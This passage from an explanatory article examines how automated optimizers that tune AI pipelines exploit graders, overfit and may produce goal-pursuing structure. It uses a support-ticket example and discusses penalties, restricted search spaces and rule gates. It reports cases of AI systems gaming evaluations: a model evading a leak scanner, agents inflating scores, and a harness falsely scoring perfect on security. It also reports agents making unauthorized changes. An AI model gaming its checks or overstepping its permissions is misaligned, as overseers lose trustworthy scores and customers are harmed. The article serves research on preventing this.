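# Limiting automated optimization of AI pipelines so that the whole system stays bounded

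## How AI pipelines are tuned from outside, and what keeping them bounded means

An AI pipeline combines models, prompts, tools and control code into one service. A part with its own inputs and outputs is called a module. Engineers used to tune pipelines by hand, rewording a prompt or swapping two steps and then running the pipeline again. Increasingly, they use automated optimizers, programs that try many versions of a pipeline and keep those with the best-scoring outcomes.

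The method works, but it carries a risk because the search optimizes only a score for the whole pipeline. Even if each module is narrow and harmless, the search can combine the modules into a service that raises the score at the customer's expense or, on a more worrying view, into a system that pursues the score by whatever means it finds. Proposals to limit the search aim to rule out these results while keeping most of the improvement.

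### The outer loop

A hypothetical support-ticket service has four modules. A retriever finds help pages and old tickets relevant to a customer's complaint. A drafter writes a reply. A checker compares the draft with company policy and passes it or sends it back. A sender delivers the reply and closes the ticket. The company judges the service by the share of tickets that close and stay closed for a week. That share is the proxy score, which the search tries to raise. It stands in for true quality, which here means whether customers' problems were solved.

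Outer optimization changes this pipeline from outside, in a loop:

1. The optimizer proposes a candidate, meaning one complete version of the pipeline. It may differ from the last version by a sentence in the drafter's prompt or by nearly everything.
2. The candidate runs on a batch of tasks.
3. A grader, which can be a test, a model or a person, assigns a score.
4. The optimizer keeps the candidate if it improves on what came before, and otherwise discards it.
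5. The loop starts again, and runs until the budget is gone.

In most current systems, the proposer is a language model. It reads the records of failed runs, guesses what went wrong and writes the next version, so the search is much better informed than random mutation. The weights of the models inside the pipeline usually stay fixed.

The loop's design space, the set of candidates it may reach, limits how far it can go. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how the field moved from tuning prompts to rearranging workflows and then to rewriting code.

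The smallest space holds prompts and settings. GEPA, a widely used prompt optimizer, keeps a pool of candidate prompts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes the procedure. GEPA picks a parent from the prompts that do best on some part of the tasks, which keeps specialized prompts in the pool alongside those that do well overall. It runs the parent on a small batch, and a second model reads the full transcripts and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA runs the revision on the whole validation set only if it beats its parent on the small batch. In *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop*, Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a budget of 5,000 single-problem attempts to tune one prompt for competition mathematics.

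A larger search space includes the workflow graph, which specifies when each module runs and what it passes to each of the others. *FlowScout* (2026) searches this space with a tree in which each node is a whole workflow and each branch is an edit to the graph. The optimizer actually runs the edited workflow, then passes the reward back up the tree to guide later edits.

The largest target of tuning is the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed model. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent rewrite that code outright, and the agent tries about 60 versions in a typical run.

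People do this because it improves performance. Huang and colleagues had nine models each improve the harness around one fixed model, starting from a minimal one that scored 29.7 on tasks kept out of the search. The best result reached 46.3, compared with 47.5 for a harness built by human engineers.

### Bounded parts, one score

Before anyone tunes it, the ticket service looks much like what Drexler (2019) recommended in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler argued that general capability need not come from a single agent with goals of its own. Developers could build it from services that each perform a bounded task, and developing new services would be another such task. The standard example is translation, where the service takes in text, returns text, and the episode ends. A translator might draw on more history, psychology and chemistry than any human knows, but its task still wouldn't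 require a plan about the world.

Drexler gives both formal and practical reasons why a large collection of such services would not add up to one big agent. Formally, there is no canonical way to add up the aims of separate agents, and a system made of rational agents need not maximize anything. In practice, services can compete or criticize one another's proposals, a client can consult one without the other, and a fixed function cannot negotiate with other services. Drexler also holds that strong optimization for a bounded task narrows a system instead of widening it. But he concedes that combinations of services can implement any agent, that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behavior that nobody intended.

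The case for services depends on their having separate jobs, and an outer loop that tunes them jointly on the whole pipeline's score weakens that separation. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), a study of prompt tuning for groups of agents, describes one optimizer that searches over all the agents' prompts together, with performance on the final task as its only signal. If the ticket service were tuned this way, the optimizer would keep the checker that coincided with the most closed tickets, and a lax checker may do that better than a strict one. The system as a whole would then be optimized for an outcome in the world, even though the services model had kept that kind of optimization out of the parts.

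A defender of Drexler could fairly reply that the loop is itself a development service, and that Drexler held that optimizing a system for a bounded task is also a bounded task. That seems right when the score depends only on the text the pipeline returns, but it's less clear when the score depends on what customers do over the following week, because the search can then raise the score by changing their behavior.

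The tuning loop optimizes only until the search ends, and it leaves a fixed pipeline behind. The more serious possibility is that this pipeline also optimizes. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn that searching a space rich enough to contain agents may turn one up. Searches often find something that can itself search for solutions, and its goal may not quite match what the outer search was meant to find. The warning is about optimization in general, and whether pipeline searches do this in practice is still disputed.

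### "Bounded" and "goal-pursuing"

A bounded pipeline has limits on its task, time, resources and effects on the world. The ticket service is bounded if it only answers support tickets, finishes its work on each one, spends no more than a set amount on computing, and changes nothing beyond the ticket and the customer's inbox.

Goal-pursuing structure is an arrangement that steers toward an outcome across varied situations, including by means nobody specified. The steering may come from the connections between modules rather than from any single module. Suppose a candidate stores every reopened ticket in a memory that the drafter consults. Although the memory only stores tickets and the drafter only writes, together they could learn which phrases discourage which customers.

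*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses "agency" for persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its courses of action as it goes, with limited resources, in an environment that nobody has fully specified. Many useful products fit that description, so a system can pursue goals and still be bounded. A chess program, for example, finds strategies its programmers never thought of but makes only legal moves. Problems arise when a system finds its own means toward an outcome and the limits on those means are missing or can be changed by the search itself.

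Both properties come in degrees. A rough check for goal pursuit is to block the way a pipeline gets its score and see whether the running pipeline, with no further search, finds another way.

### Three failures that people confuse

Suppose the search on the ticket service produces 1,000 candidates. 990 differ in ordinary ways: some retrieve better pages, some write clearer replies, and some are worse than the original. The other 10 make tickets hard to reopen. For example, one puts the reopening link below a long signature, and another sends its messages from an address that doesn't accept replies. These 10 get the ten highest scores, so a search that keeps the best scorer always picks one of them, while a random choice would pick one only 1% of the time.

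Here the search has exploited the grader. An exploit is a feature of a candidate that raises the proxy score without raising true quality. A search can find exploits simply by keeping whatever scores well, without any model of the flaw in the measure. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about optimizers generally and reports a case from a production system. One change to a prompt introduced vocabulary that the judge model tended to accept, and the share of explanations it accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

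Sometimes the proposer itself exploits the evaluation. When Huang and colleagues audited their runs, they found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had evaded a scanner meant to catch leaked benchmark answers, and they set the affected scores to zero. A harness that can write to its own scoring files could raise its score more directly by editing them, so careful experimenters block its access to those files.

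Overfitting is a different failure, in which the search fits the pipeline to the particular tasks it practices on. A drafter whose prompt has come to contain the answers to last month's 200 test tickets will do very well on those tickets, but not necessarily on new ones. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, saw something close to this when they used GEPA on a set of computer-terminal tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and much of it was lessons named after individual tasks. The pass rate on the tuned tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on a larger set that added new tasks, the tuned agent passed 54.5%, against 56.8% for the untuned agent. That gap is small, and Wang and colleagues work for a company whose own optimizer won the comparison, so the prompt itself is better evidence of overfitting than the scores. Zhang and colleagues, who develop GEPA,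 also saw a standard run score nine points lower on new mathematics problems than it had in validation.

In principle, the two failures need different checks. New tasks expose overfitting, because the memorized answers no longer apply. They don't expose the hidden reopening link, which works just as well on next month's tickets. Catching the link requires a new way of grading, such as phoning the customer.

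Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, searched for harnesses that write secure code, grading each result by whether the program worked and whether known attacks on it failed. In one variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any candidate that did not lower the rate of working programs. The search reported a perfect score on all 30 search tasks, whereas the original harness had scored 46.7% on the combined measure. When the researchers read through the runs, they saw that the code was not secure. The scoring files had been locked throughout, and nobody had tampered with them. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the proposer was trying to improve on. The score therefore stopped reflecting security partly because tasks were reused, and their remedy is to judge security on tasks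 outside the search.

People most often confuse these failures with acquiring goal-pursuing structure, but neither a memorized answer nor a hidden link is an example of it. The candidate that buries the link does so for every customer, and it loses its advantage if the company puts the link back at the top. A goal-pursuing candidate would respond to that change. It might detect that reopened tickets were rising again and start delaying its replies to the customers most likely to complain. Such a pipeline could pass a test on new tickets, and it could also pass a check by an additional grader if honest service happened to be the best way to score highly under test conditions. There is plenty of evidence of overfitting and exploited graders, but it doesn't by itself show that pipeline searches produce goal-pursuing candidates.

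### Goodhart's law

The gap between score and quality has a name. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. In terms of the ticket service they are:

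- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, so the winning candidate is partly the one that happened to draw easy tickets.
- **Extremal:** hard selection reaches regions where the old relation no longer holds, so that fewer reopened tickets mean better answers among ordinary candidates, while a candidate with almost none has probably got there some other way.
- **Causal:** the intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal, because satisfied customers leave tickets closed but a customer who can't reopen a ticket is not thereby satisfied.
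- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals works on the measure, as a contractor paid per closed ticket might, or a candidate that contains a strategy of its own.

The regressional form is always present when the measure is inexact. In the simplest model, the score equals quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. If quality and error vary equally across candidates, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. The winner is still probably better than most. The other forms can produce a winner that is worse than the version the company started with. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the forms tend to appear in sequence as optimization gets stronger: regressional, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial. If so, a team that has run a light search without trouble has learned little about what a heavy one would do.

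### Proposed limits on the search

Few of the people behind the main proposals wrote about pipeline search as such. Most of the arguments come from decision theory, statistics, machine learning and the debate over AI services, and someone has to carry them over, often without a direct test. The positions are these:

- Give the search a bounded objective, and charge candidates for resources and side effects.
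- Let the search change only certain parts of the pipeline.
- Tune each module to a local specification, a statement of what it must do that a tester can check without the final outcome.
- Choose at random among good candidates instead of taking the best.
- Stop the search before score and quality part.
- Test the result on held-out tasks, which the search never sees.
- Use several independent graders and metrics.
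- Leave the final choice to people.
- Expect such limits to fail under enough pressure, or to guard against the wrong danger, as critics of the other eight do.

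## Bounding the objective and charging for resources and side effects

Drexler argues that strong optimization, usually seen as a source of danger, makes a system safer under the right objective. If he is correct, a company can run the search at full strength, provided it changes what the search is rewarded for.

The argument starts from engineering, where optimizing a design for one job limits its ability to do others. A race car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an optimizer penalized for every resource a system uses will leave out whatever the task doesn't need. In an AI system, that includes knowledge, inference and planning about other matters. A perverse plan, one that reaches the goal by some mechanism nobody foresaw, requires planning, which takes computation. If the penalty on computation is high enough, the optimizer should remove the capacity for such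 plans. Drexler writes that components optimized this way will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The approach is attractive partly because nobody has to foresee a perverse plan to prevent it.

The argument requires an objective bounded in space, time and scope, so that effects far away, much later or on other matters add nothing to the score. The objective must also charge for resources and for unintended effects that people care about. A stronger search will then actively reduce those effects. Developers can choose the weights on these charges to shape the system, so the weights needn't match market prices. Drexler's further premise, that the optimizing is itself a bounded task, depends on similar limits, namely given machines and a fairly short time.

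In a pipeline, a bound on time excludes later harms as well as later gains. The ticket service's score covers one week, so the search gains nothing by arranging events in the second week. But it also loses nothing if a frustrated customer cancels then, and only a charge for side effects would make the search account for that loss.

The bound on scope is harder to meet when the score depends on what customers do. Drexler holds that optimizing advice for its results favors manipulating the people who take it.

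The premise that off-task capability requires extra resources is the part of the race car analogy that applies least to pipelines. A race car is designed from scratch, whereas a pipeline is usually built around a general model with fixed weights. That model can write a manipulative letter even if no ticket requires one, and trimming the drafter's prompt doesn't remove that ability. A resource charge can still discourage what the harness adds, such as memory, tools and repeated calls, or push the search toward a smaller model. This does much less than the race car analogy suggests, but it is still useful because a pipeline would need memory and tools to adapt its behavior over many tickets.

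### Writing the charges down

For a candidate c, the penalized objective is

J(c) = S(c) − λ·C(c) − μ·E(c)

where S is the proxy score, C is the cost of running the candidate and E is its off-task effect. The weights λ and μ are exchange rates. They fix how much score a candidate must gain to justify another dollar of computing or another unit of side effect.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the same form, without the cost term, for a single powerful AI. It also requires that the score have a ceiling and that getting close to the ceiling not be too difficult. Otherwise a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. The share of tickets that stay closed can't exceed 1, so if the current pipeline scores 0.80, no candidate can gain more than 0.20, and that gain can't outweigh more than 0.20/μ of added side effect. The raw number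 of closed tickets has no such ceiling, so a candidate that found a way to generate easy tickets could gain enough to outweigh almost any side effect.

The obvious way to choose μ is to start with a weight so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe because nobody knows how wide the useful range is. A developer could lower the weight in a million small steps while the system does nothing, then skip the safe settings and land on a dangerous one.

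A hard budget rejects any candidate that uses more than a fixed amount of resources, whatever it scores, so there is no need to set an exchange rate between score and resource use. The drawback is that even a slight overrun counts as a complete failure. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rerun the code behind published research, and 17 of the 56 failures they classified were timeouts. In one, the agent had computed the right value but reached its 45-minute limit before it could submit the answer.

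Another option is to keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both quality and resource use, and to choose from this frontier afterwards. Lee and colleagues do this in their harness search. On text classification, their harness reached 48.6% accuracy with 11,400 extra tokens of context, while the best hand-designed one reached 40.9% with 50,800. Someone still has to decide how to weigh quality against resource use, but they can see how much quality each saving would give up.

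A developer can also give every candidate the same resource budget, so that none wins by using more than the others. This doesn't reward candidates for using less than the budget. Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to optimizers, allowing each one they compare the same number of evaluations.

### What a charge for resources buys

There is good evidence that optimizing without charging for resources leads to waste. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared elaborate coding agents with simple baselines on 164 short programming problems. One baseline called the model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. Its accuracy was not significantly different from the best agent's. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and a third cost over 50 times more.

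They then included cost in the search itself, which makes their work the most direct test of the proposal. Using DSPy, a framework for tuning pipelines, they searched over each module's prompt examples, formatting instructions and randomness, rewarding accuracy and penalizing prompt length. The task was to find the Wikipedia pages needed to answer a question. Compared with DSPy's standard optimizers, this cut running costs by 53% with one model and 41% with another, at similar accuracy.

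Larger comparisons found similar results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one benchmark, and extra reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In the group's 2026 results, Nadgir and colleagues found that two agents tied at 97.4% accuracy, though one cost about 60% less.

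So a search can often cut spending heavily with little loss, but these studies mostly didn't test whether the cheaper system is also safer. One observation in the 2025 study suggests that cost is a poor guide to side effects. Kapoor and colleagues read the logs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They note that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. A charge for computing wouldn't distinguish between those two agents either.

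Cost is also hard to measure. Nadgir and colleagues found that efficiency measured in tokens differs from efficiency measured in dollars, partly because providers price and store repeated text differently. Recorded costs can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited the 2025 leaderboard and found that its cost column counted some model calls twice. The error affected 44 of the 94 rows that Liu could match to logs. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99, and either figure would have looked plausible. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error, so its dollar comparisons need some caution. An automated search that minimized such a number would favor candidates whose calls happened to be logged once and report the result as a saving.

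### A charge that suppressed useful work

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained language models to answer questions using a search engine. When they rewarded only correct answers, nearly every run used the search engine by step 50 of training. Eventually about half of all searches came after the model already had enough evidence. This is the waste we would expect from Drexler's argument when the objective doesn't penalize resource use.

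A fixed penalty per search sharply reduced the number of searches, but accuracy fell below that of the model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. The penalty applied equally to necessary and redundant searches. The right amount of searching also changed during training, as the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

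The paper's own method runs each question with and without the search engine. If the model can answer reliably without it, the method penalizes every search. If the model needs the engine, the method penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a correct answer. In unclear cases it penalizes none. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving. With the smaller of two models, the method reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, against 43.6% and 1.89 for the strongest rival. With the larger model, it was about a percentage point less accurate than the best rival but searched less than half as often. Applying the penalty from the start cut the smaller model's accuracy to 40.9%.

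*AI-SearchPlanner* (2025), which trains a separate planner to decide when to search, reports a milder result from a fixed weight. As the weight on cost increased from 0.005 to 0.25, the number of search turns fell toward one, while answer quality rose slightly and then declined.

Both experiments changed model weights, which pipeline searches usually leave alone, so a training collapse may have no counterpart there, but the suppression of useful work probably does. A search penalized for every retrieval could shrink the ticket service's retriever until the drafter lacks the information it needs. A sensible precaution, borrowed from Tang and colleagues, is to compare penalties only among candidates that already meet a quality standard.

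### Measuring effects outside the task

The most practical measure of off-task effect compares what a pipeline changed with what it was allowed to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with an authorization set listing the permitted changes. Every successful change outside that set counts as an off-task effect. In one task, an agent must reply to a customer's email about an outage, and it fails if it also comments on a linked internal ticket.

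Across eleven models, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Most of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. Two models with success rates of 87.6% and 88.1% made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs, respectively, so a search that selects on success alone would rate them almost equally. Adding a confirmation policy to the prompt cut violations by 52–71% in the three models tested, but reduced success by 13–17 percentage points.

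The same problem arises in coding. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent completes a harmless request but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way.

Authorization is an imperfect proxy for harmlessness, because a harmless comment outside the authorized set counts against the agent and a damaging email inside it doesn't. Research on impact measures tries to measure damage directly without listing every form of it. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI was switched on with the world in which it never was. They describe both by a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They define impact as the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values of these facts. The hope is that an AI can't gain much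 power without changing some of them.

Nobody can compute that for the whole world, but a company could try a small version by sending some customers to the new candidate and others to the old pipeline, then comparing phone calls, refund requests and cancellations.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes two other measures, both based on lost options. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how much an agent's actions reduce the number of reachable states compared with a baseline. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, penalizes changes that reduce the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares such penalties in gridworlds, small simulated grids where a program can keep track of the states it has met. Customer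 service has no comparable list of states. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) say that low impact is hard to formalize.

These measures are also hard to apply to a pipeline because they would have to count what the customer can still do. A pipeline that hides the reopening link keeps all its own options but removes one of the customer's.

### The ticket service with prices attached

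Suppose the search has narrowed to three versions of the ticket service. All the numbers in this example are invented. To measure recourse, the company asks testers to pose as customers whose problem wasn't solved, and records how many fail to reopen the ticket. Each version loses half a point of score per dollar of computing and half a point for a complete loss of recourse.

| Candidate | Share staying closed | Computing per ticket | Testers unable to reopen | After computing charge | After both charges |
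|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pipeline | 0.80 | $0.10 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Better retrieval | 0.84 | $0.20 | 5% | 0.74 | 0.715 |
| Hidden reopening link | 0.93 | $0.10 | 60% | 0.88 | 0.58 |

The computing charge widens the exploit's lead over the highest-scoring legitimate option from 0.09 to 0.13, because moving a link uses no extra computing while better answers require more retrieval. The charge also makes the real improvement score lower than the current pipeline, which wouldn't happen if the charge's weight were under 0.4.

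The alternatives also fail to exclude the hidden link. A hard budget of $0.15 rejects the better retriever and accepts the hidden link. A frontier of score and cost leaves only the hidden link, because it scores highest and nothing is cheaper. Equal budgets don't exclude it, and counting unauthorized changes doesn't catch it, because the service has permission to email its customers.

Only the charge for lost recourse removes the exploit, and only if its weight, μ, is large enough. At the current computing charge, the search selects the hidden link until μ reaches about 0.24. The change is abrupt, as Armstrong and Levinstein feared, and there is no setting at which the search picks a slightly less obstructive version.

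### Effects nobody priced

Drexler's claim therefore depends on how completely the objective penalizes resource use and side effects. A stronger search does more to reduce penalized effects, but it is also more likely to find unpenalized effects that raise the score.

A complete list of harms is hard to write because the company must think of each harm, such as the loss of recourse, before it can penalize it. A drafter that made customers feel like a nuisance would pass the test above, since testers instructed to reopen the ticket will do so anyway. Drexler proposes training models to predict what people would disapprove of. These models could help raise concerns, but including one in the objective gives the optimizer another grader to exploit, like the judge in Wahi's production system that responded to vocabulary. Armstrong and Levinstein's broad comparison needs no list of harms, but it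 also penalizes good effects. They propose exempting the intended output from the penalty, and concede that this does not make the output itself safe. That is a serious gap for the ticket service, because the exploit is in the email to the customer.

Candidates can also keep a charge low without serving its purpose. An agent that asks for confirmation before every step makes no unauthorized changes but is nearly useless, which is why *Task Success Is Not Enough* also tracks unnecessary questions. A pipeline can use less computing by making customers fill in a long form, which takes up time that nobody measures. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, so a company should charge for the whole pipeline's effects across all tickets, rather than module by module. They propose a patch, but admit that patching stops when people run out of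 objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

Acquiring resources may also reduce a pipeline's total costs. In a harmless example, Kapoor and colleagues' cost-aware search spent more on tuning at the start but made the pipeline cheaper overall after about 1,350 tasks. Similarly, a ticket service that runs for months might save money by building a file on every customer or keeping account access, and a charge on total spending would reward that. Drexler's bound on time prevents this if each ticket is a separate episode and nothing carries over, because an investment that needs 1,350 tickets to recover its cost never does. Many services need some memory between tickets, though. For those, a fixed cap on what the pipeline may store or access is safer than a charge, because the cap holds no matter how much money exceeding it would save.

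## Restricting which parts of the pipeline the search may change

Restricting the design space works like a fixed cap on storage or access. The search can't select an exploit outside that space, no matter how well the exploit would score or how long the search runs.

One exploit in the ticket service sent messages from an address that doesn't accept replies. That address is a setting in the sender, so the search can't change it if the company lets it edit only the retriever's and drafter's prompts. The buried reopening link is harder to rule out, because a drafter prompt that asks for a long, warm sign-off would push the link down the page. To prevent this, the company would have to anticipate the problem and set the link's position in a template that the search can't edit.

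### What a smaller space guarantees

Wahi gives a short formal version of the argument. For a candidate c, let g(c) be its expected proxy score minus its expected true quality, both on the same scale. If every candidate in class A also belongs to class B, then

largest g(c) in A ≤ largest g(c) in B

B contains every candidate in A, so the largest gap in B is at least as large as the largest gap in A. The worst case for a search that may edit only prompts therefore can't be worse than for one that may edit the same prompts and the workflow.

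This guarantee is limited. The two sides can be equal, so a restriction that still allows the worst exploit doesn't improve the worst case. The result also can't be used to rank classes that only partly overlap, such as prompt edits and changes to the order of modules. Most importantly, it covers every candidate in a class, whether or not a search would find it. A search over all possible code may exhaust its budget before reaching an exploit that a prompt optimizer finds quickly. The search also selects for the highest score rather than the largest gap, and a candidate may score highly because it is good.

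A candidate that behaves more like the original pipeline can be less safe, as a counterexample from Wahi shows. A system chooses among three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the grader gives full marks to the second. One class of changes lets the system shift heavily toward the first output, and another lets it shift slightly toward the second. The heavy shift is about twenty times larger in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Yet the largest gap between the grader's score and the true value is 0.33 in the class that allows the heavy shift and 0.40 in the class that allows the slight one.

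A second toy model, with five outputs, suggests that a small design space can keep the search away from exploits far from the current pipeline but may do little about those close to it. When the grader overrated rare, poor outputs, heavy optimization ended at a true quality of 0.40 without restrictions and 0.60 with a restricted family of changes. When the grader instead overrated the most common output, true quality under the restricted family fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

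### Where to draw the boundary

The simplest restriction fixes the workflow and lets the search tune the prompts. A looser one lets the search rearrange approved modules. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes two systems that do this, AgentSquare and Archon. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) fixes the underlying framework, so candidates may differ in their instructions, skills and tools but must use the same kinds of component and run them with the same machinery.

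Typed interfaces limit what added code may change at each point in a run. In *HarnessX* (2026), code that runs just before a tool call may change the tool's input and its approval flag, while code that runs at the end of a task may only read. A typed interface can still allow unsafe changes. For example, a company might well want to prevent the search from changing the approval flag.

The restriction with the clearest justification is to stop the search from changing how its results are graded. *HERA* (2026) lets its optimizer rewrite prompts, memory, tools and control logic, but not scoring rules, data splits or budgets. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lets an outer search change the evaluator's prompt and the scoring function, so the search could raise the score by lowering the standard. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows edits to the evaluator only when the evaluator's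 results diverge from those of a real-world evaluator.

Permissions need similar protection. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that creating a capability never confer authority. Under that rule, a search could write a refund tool for the ticket service, but the tool couldn't issue refunds until someone outside the search granted it access.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on credit pipelines, argues that the search should change only the harness because a supervisor can review those changes. A supervisor can read, test and reverse a change to instructions or code, whereas a change to model weights doesn't break down into named edits. The restriction also prevents the system from learning anything that instructions and combinations of existing parts can't express.

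For the ticket service, each restriction leaves something open:

| Restriction | Exploit it blocks | Exploit still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, tunable prompts | Skipping the checker | A long sign-off that pushes the reopening link out of sight |
| Approved modules only | A new module that delays replies to likely complainers | An approved but lax checker |
| Typed interfaces | A drafter that changes the sending address | A discouraging reply in the correct format |
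| No edits to grader or permissions | Rewriting the scoring file | Any reply that misleads the grader |
| Caps on edits and prompt length | Pasting in answers to 200 test tickets | One harmful sentence |

### Why a cap on text is not a cap on behavior

Caps on edits make memorization harder because they keep the prompt from growing freely enough to include the test cases one by one. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a production loop for tuning prompts that normally rejects any patch with more than two instruction edits or more than one new example. But changes can add up over many rounds, and a single edit can replace a large block of text. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component at a time, which likewise limits each step but not the total change over many steps.

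The deeper problem is that the amount of text changed is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. There is a bound on how far a change can widen the gap between score and quality, but it depends on behavior. If the grader's error always lies within a range of width M, then Wahi shows that

increase in the gap ≤ M·√(d/2)

where d is the KL divergence of the new outputs from the old ones, averaged over tasks. If both scores run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the increase to 0.2. The number of edited words doesn't appear in the formula. "Never mention that tickets can be reopened" is one short line, and it could affect every reply, while a thousand words about a discontinued product might affect almost none.

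Companies that rent a model often can't calculate d, though they can compare old and new replies on a fixed set of probe tickets.

Wahi reports an extreme case from an early prototype, in which the optimizer was tuning a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the judge's whole rubric with a short placeholder, an edit that a limit on prompt length would not have stopped. The scoring program couldn't parse the judge's new output, so it silently entered a 3 for everything. Since human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the ruined prompt.

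Over roughly fifty later rounds, the mechanical checks caught some bad patches, including three with instructions for the model to read files or run commands. But six others passed both the checks and a model's review, then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The loop reversed them only after rerunning the tests.

### Stating a rule and enforcing it

A restriction can be an instruction to the proposer or a limit built into the software the proposer works in. Many published systems rely heavily on instructions.

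*HARNESS COMPASS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate meant to admit only edits that would help on tasks the optimizer has never seen. The gate is a passage in the system prompt of the agent that proposes the edits. An edit may not name a task, a test or a private piece of the code under repair, and added code may not branch on words that appear only in particular tasks. Each lesson must be a general principle with a condition for applying it. New executable parts must perform an action, such as running a test, while advice belongs in the system prompt or memory.

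The evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The search ran on 50 of them, and the other 450 were held out. The baseline was AHE, an earlier optimizer that searches more freely.

| Harness | Rounds of search | Solved, 50 search tasks | Solved, 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Gate only | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
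| Gate and agent feedback | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

With the gate alone, scores rose by 8 points on the search tasks and 6.8 on new ones, while AHE gained 9 and only 3.1. Some of that difference may be due to the shorter search, which had less time to overfit. The fourth row shows that written rules can fail. With the gate still in place, performance on new tasks fell while the search score rose once the proposer also received the agents' own accounts of their failures. The full system recovered the loss with a merging step that discards redundant, doubtful and task-specific edits.

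Even if perfectly enforced, a gate of this kind would address overfitting but not exploits of the grader. It would allow an instruction to make the reopening link hard to find, because that instruction names no particular ticket.

AutoSOTA, the system that Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOTA*, built to improve on published machine-learning results, has rules aimed at exploits. It reproduces a paper's experiment, then edits the code to beat the original result. In early trials, agents inflated their scores by invalid means more often than the researchers had expected. The system now has six fixed rules:

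1. Keep the parameters of the evaluation metric.
2. Leave the evaluation script alone.
3. Take predictions from the model, and never fabricate or overwrite them.
4. Don't improve the main metric by significantly worsening others.
5. Keep test data out of training.
6. Don't alter the dataset.

The main prompt describes the rules as absolute prohibitions, and the agent must also identify constraints specific to each paper. It then checks its list of ideas against the rules, and checks again when it comes up with new ideas during the search. AutoSOTA improved on 105 of 125 papers, by nearly 10% on average. The reliability of that figure depends partly on these audits, in which the same agent proposes ideas and decides whether they break a rule. Read-only files could enforce the bans on editing the script and the dataset. The rule about trading one metric against another is much harder to enforce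 automatically because it requires judgment.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how well a written rule deters coding agents from taking shortcuts. They gave seven agents small prediction tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up each one's usual value instead of learning a general pattern. Half the runs included a validity rule that warned against such shortcuts.

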